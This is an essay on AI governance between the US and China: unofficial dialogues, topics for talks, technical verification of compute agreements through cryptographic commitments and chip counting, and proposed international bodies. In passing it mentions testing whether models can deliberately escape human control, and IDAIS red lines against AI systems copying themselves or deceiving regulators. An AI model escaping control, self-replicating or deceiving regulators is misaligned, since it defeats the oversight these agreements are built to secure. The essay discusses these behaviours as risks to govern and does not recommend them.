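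Unlike a domestic campaign, advocacy for an agreement must also persuade at least two governments, and an American foundation can pay for a campaign in Washington or Canberra but hardly for one in Beijing. Unofficial dialogue is one of the few ways a private funder can reach both sides. For someone who wants an agreement soon, the 4% that went to dialogue may be a better target for criticism than the larger sums that went to research.

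## What the supported work says about agreements, verification and institutions

Matt Sheehan leads the only international project known to have come through the call. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that binding commitments "with real teeth" are probably not possible for the two countries right now. He instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the dangers of its own AI systems for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share part of what they learned.

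Sheehan thinks the most useful thing to share is how to test whether a model can find new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. Discussing how to detect an ability can also teach others how to build it, so he would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. China has less experience with this research but more with regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. He thinks American officials could learn from how that system works without copying its controls on speech.

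Talks would also give each side some idea of what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder. Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other, but an official who can discuss a risk in detail has probably worked on it, which is evidence of what that government might do, though no guarantee. He would keep chip export controls out of the talks, because he thinks safety work offered as a concession would be half-hearted.

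This aim is much smaller than the "effective, broad, and multilateral" governance that the call described. It involves two states and no shared rules. It could start before anyone had solved verification, but Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

His caution draws on years of studying Chinese policy. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) traced regulations, ministries and economic conditions since 2017. They found that Beijing loosened its rules when it felt technologically weak and tightened them when it felt strong. For example, after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, regulators softened a strict draft on generative AI when Chinese scholars and companies objected. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 broke this pattern. The leadership was now confident about AI but worried about the economy, which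 made its next moves harder to predict.

Singer and Sheehan also describe official US-Chinese talks in Geneva in May 2024. The talks stalled, apparently because the two governments sent people with different jobs. The American delegation included technical experts who wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese one consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities.

Neither publication names a funder. Both appeared during the two years of the Carnegie grant and match its subject, but that doesn't show that the grant paid for them.

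### Topics for American and Chinese experts

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) takes a more systematic approach to choosing subjects for talks. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, from the Safe AI Forum, Oxford and other institutions, collected 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American) in April 2024, including laws, standards, company papers and two proposals for a Chinese AI law. They read the documents in the original languages, marked 430 passages by the risk or policy each concerned, and rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

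The overlap was strong on unreliable systems, on telling users how a system works, on consulting outside experts and on using AI to improve safety. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and the testing of models, and weak on privacy and legal liability. From these ratings the team proposed four sets of talks:

- between governments, on testing models for abilities that threaten national security and keeping those abilities from terrorists and other non-state groups
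- in standards bodies, on the reliability and robustness of commercial products
- between companies, on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
- in unofficial dialogues, on compute thresholds, registers of models and the use of AI in safety work

The division by forum is sensible because it keeps secret matters with officials and lets engineers discuss ordinary product safety. The ratings are less solid. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and many came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Two authors rated each overlap independently and settled differences by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they had initially agreed.

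Similar wording can also refer to different concerns. One Chinese test of AI models treated hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials were asking whether a model would make a chemical weapon easier to build. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable, and two rivals may gain more from discussing a dangerous disagreement. In their acknowledgements, they thank readers and the researchers who let them use a classification scheme, but no funder.

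The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) already provide one of the unofficial forums the team had in mind. The Safe AI Forum, which runs them, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2025, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). That announcement doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. Each dialogue has ended with a public statement. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that in 2023 the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024, they proposed "red lines", including that AI systems should not copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. IDAIS also lists a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai on the risk of misaligned AI.

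Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped lay the groundwork for several arms control treaties. Pugwash is a best case for such meetings. The AI dialogues have so far produced statements, and a red line against deceiving regulators means little unless someone can detect the deception.

### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

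In their Oxford report on detection, published in July 2025, Harack and colleagues call the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. In most agreements, each state would play both roles.

To avoid depending on favourable conditions, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that better algorithms would quickly reduce the compute needed. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI, and that an agreement might have to cover even those secret uses. They then judged how far states could verify different kinds of agreement.

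| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
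| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without safety tests. Each would first declare its data centres and chips. The other could compare the declaration with satellite images, investment in power supply and intelligence reports. Chips are the natural thing to control because they are physical objects and can't be copied as easily as data and algorithms.

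Inspectors from both states would then examine the hardware and monitor it continuously. While running, a data centre would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from its code and data. Nobody can recover the data from such a string, but if the Prover later presents a file, a computer can check whether the string was calculated from that file.

The check would take place in a separate, neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. Neither state could read the other's data there. The Prover would send its files in encrypted form, and computers at the centre would confirm that the files matched the earlier commitments. They would then run tests on the files, including some that the Verifier had kept secret. Only the results would leave the data centre. For instance, the Verifier might learn that a training run had stayed within the limit,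 without seeing the model.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have. The other puts devices in the network that connects the chips, to record commitments for all the traffic. Adding new functions to the chips themselves would take years, and a rival could not examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices can use older manufacturing methods, so the parties could inspect them more easily or even make them together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. They also say that the cost, difficulty and time of using them at scale are uncertain, so the estimate of several months is best read as what an urgent effort might achieve.

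Much of the system still needs development. Engineers would have to show that confidential computing can withstand the most capable hackers, build the network devices, work out how to inspect an entire data centre, and design a neutral data centre that both sides would trust with their secrets. Armed forces might also want data centres in movable containers, which inspectors could check before their owners moved them to undisclosed locations.

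Some of this has been tried. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, in which the participants could inspect the checking code together. Code has an advantage over a human inspector, who can remember things that the inspection did not require. But the participants wanted the demonstration to work, so it was a much easier test than verification between two hostile states would be.

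According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but physical inspections of data centres can often replace them if governments are willing. Harack and colleagues think human inspection could begin fairly quickly, but would not make an agreement depend on it alone. A government that wants an agreement soon might have to choose between revealing more to inspectors and waiting for better technology.

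Oxford's web page for the report does not name a funder. The report appeared only four months after Open Philanthropy's large grant to the Oxford initiative, so the grant probably came after much of the work had begun. The report's 27 authors include people from five organisations that Open Philanthropy has funded: the Oxford initiative, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Safe AI Forum, the Center for a New American Security and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. These affiliations show how closely the field's researchers work together, but not who paid for their time on the report.

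### Counting the chips

Some simple arithmetic shows why the first step, the declaration, matters so much. Suppose the agreement sets its limit at 10^26 operations, the level above which Biden's order required companies to report a general model. Suppose also that one chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run at the limit would then need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

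The forbidden run would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A state that had hidden 50,000 of these chips could finish it in about 58 days. If the state owned two million in all, inspectors could find 97.5% of them and still miss enough for the run.

Under the pessimistic assumptions, the state could divide its hidden chips among 50 sites of 1,000 each, which would be harder to spot than one large data centre. If better algorithms halved the operations needed to train an equally capable model, the state could finish in 29 days, and a limit fixed at 10^26 operations would allow much more capable models than intended.

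The neutral data centre offers no protection here, because it can test only the work a state submits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a verification regime as "only as robust as its weakest completion of a subgoal". Harack and colleagues recommend that states start by expanding their tracking of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Counting chips from the factory onward is more reliable than searching for hidden ones years later. Harack and colleagues also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover those cards too or limit their capabilities.

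### New bodies and the United Nations

Someone would have to run the neutral data centre and keep count of the chips. Researchers have proposed many international bodies for AI, but most proposals depend on governments agreeing to create one. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Centre for International Governance Innovation, 2024), Harris and Deb suggest that donors pay for one and start work at once.

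Harris and Deb argue that governments write rules more slowly than companies develop AI, and that a company can leave a country whose rules it dislikes, or threaten to. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once threatened to withdraw its products from Europe over a proposed rule on copyrighted training data, though he later backed down. The interim body would bring together governments writing incompatible rules, gather legal and technical experts, develop good practices, and publish what it learned. Foundations can take risks with their money that governments cannot. Harris and Deb estimate that private US foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy.

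Such a body could begin quickly and help governments compare their rules, but it couldn't enter a data centre or oblige a state to disclose anything. The Chinese government might also distrust an institution that American foundations had designed and paid for, which would be a serious handicap if the body was meant to become a neutral inspector. The paper names the centre's backers as the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, Jim Balsillie, but doesn't mention Open Philanthropy among them. Open Philanthropy's grant supported the centre's Global AI Risks Initiative, and the paper's credits don't connect the paper with that initiative.

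The United Nations has more legitimacy but less focus. In July 2026 it held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first meeting of all its members devoted to the subject, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the General Assembly set up the dialogue to discuss the subject and exchange good practices. Its purpose was not to negotiate limits.

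More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth.

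The Simon Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded to promote cooperation on frontier AI, encounters these priorities in its work with the UN. A proposal on catastrophic risk would probably attract more governments if it also offered them access to AI or training for their officials. The fact that the institute is also in Geneva is not evidence that it shaped the meeting.

### Whether rivals would accept limits

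The main objection to this work is that the strongest states will not agree to limits or will not keep to them. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version he often hears: America cannot slow down unless China does, "China won't slow down", and "Therefore we can't slow down."

American and Chinese officials made similar points in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It also quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who the same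 day called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance".

Sheehan's more recent work gives some reason to doubt the claim about China. For *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) examined official statements and Chinese media and spoke to people in the country's AI policy community. They found more scepticism than rejection. Official anger focused on the tighter chip controls on China that Amodei had called for alongside his proposal. Other critics questioned his motives or thought a slowdown impractical, while some influential specialists said privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in the idea. Private remarks aren't government policy, and Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the Chinese policy community is in no way embracing a slowdown. But sceptics may respond to better terms or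 evidence.

Verification could improve the terms. A state that can't detect cheating has little reason to restrain itself, which is why Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, where two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. Suppose that a state would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught, and that p is the chance of detection. Its expected gain is

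(1 − p) × 10 − p × 20 = 10 − 30p.

At a 20% chance of detection, cheating has an expected gain of 4 units, and at 50% it has an expected loss of 5. Verification can therefore change the decision without being perfect, but it has to be very good if the prize is large. A state that expected to gain 100 units, because it believed the first country with superhuman AI would dominate the rest, would cheat unless the chance of detection was above 83%.

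This makes partial agreements more promising than a general halt. A state gives up little by promising to report accidents or share safety tests, so it gains little by breaking the promise, and modest checks may be enough. A limit on the most powerful models creates the strongest temptation to cheat, so it needs the most complete verification. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about the technology but say that most AI computing will remain unverifiable without political will.

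The talks of 2026 show that the two governments want at least the modest kind of agreement. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese State Council said in November. The two leaders did not conclude a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

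These plans resemble Sheehan's proposal, but he can't take credit for the idea of a dialogue. The governments had agreed to hold one after their summit in May, two months before he published the proposal. No public evidence shows that any other grantee brought the dialogue about either. The plans do suggest demand for people who know what an incident report should contain and which safety tests two rivals can safely discuss.
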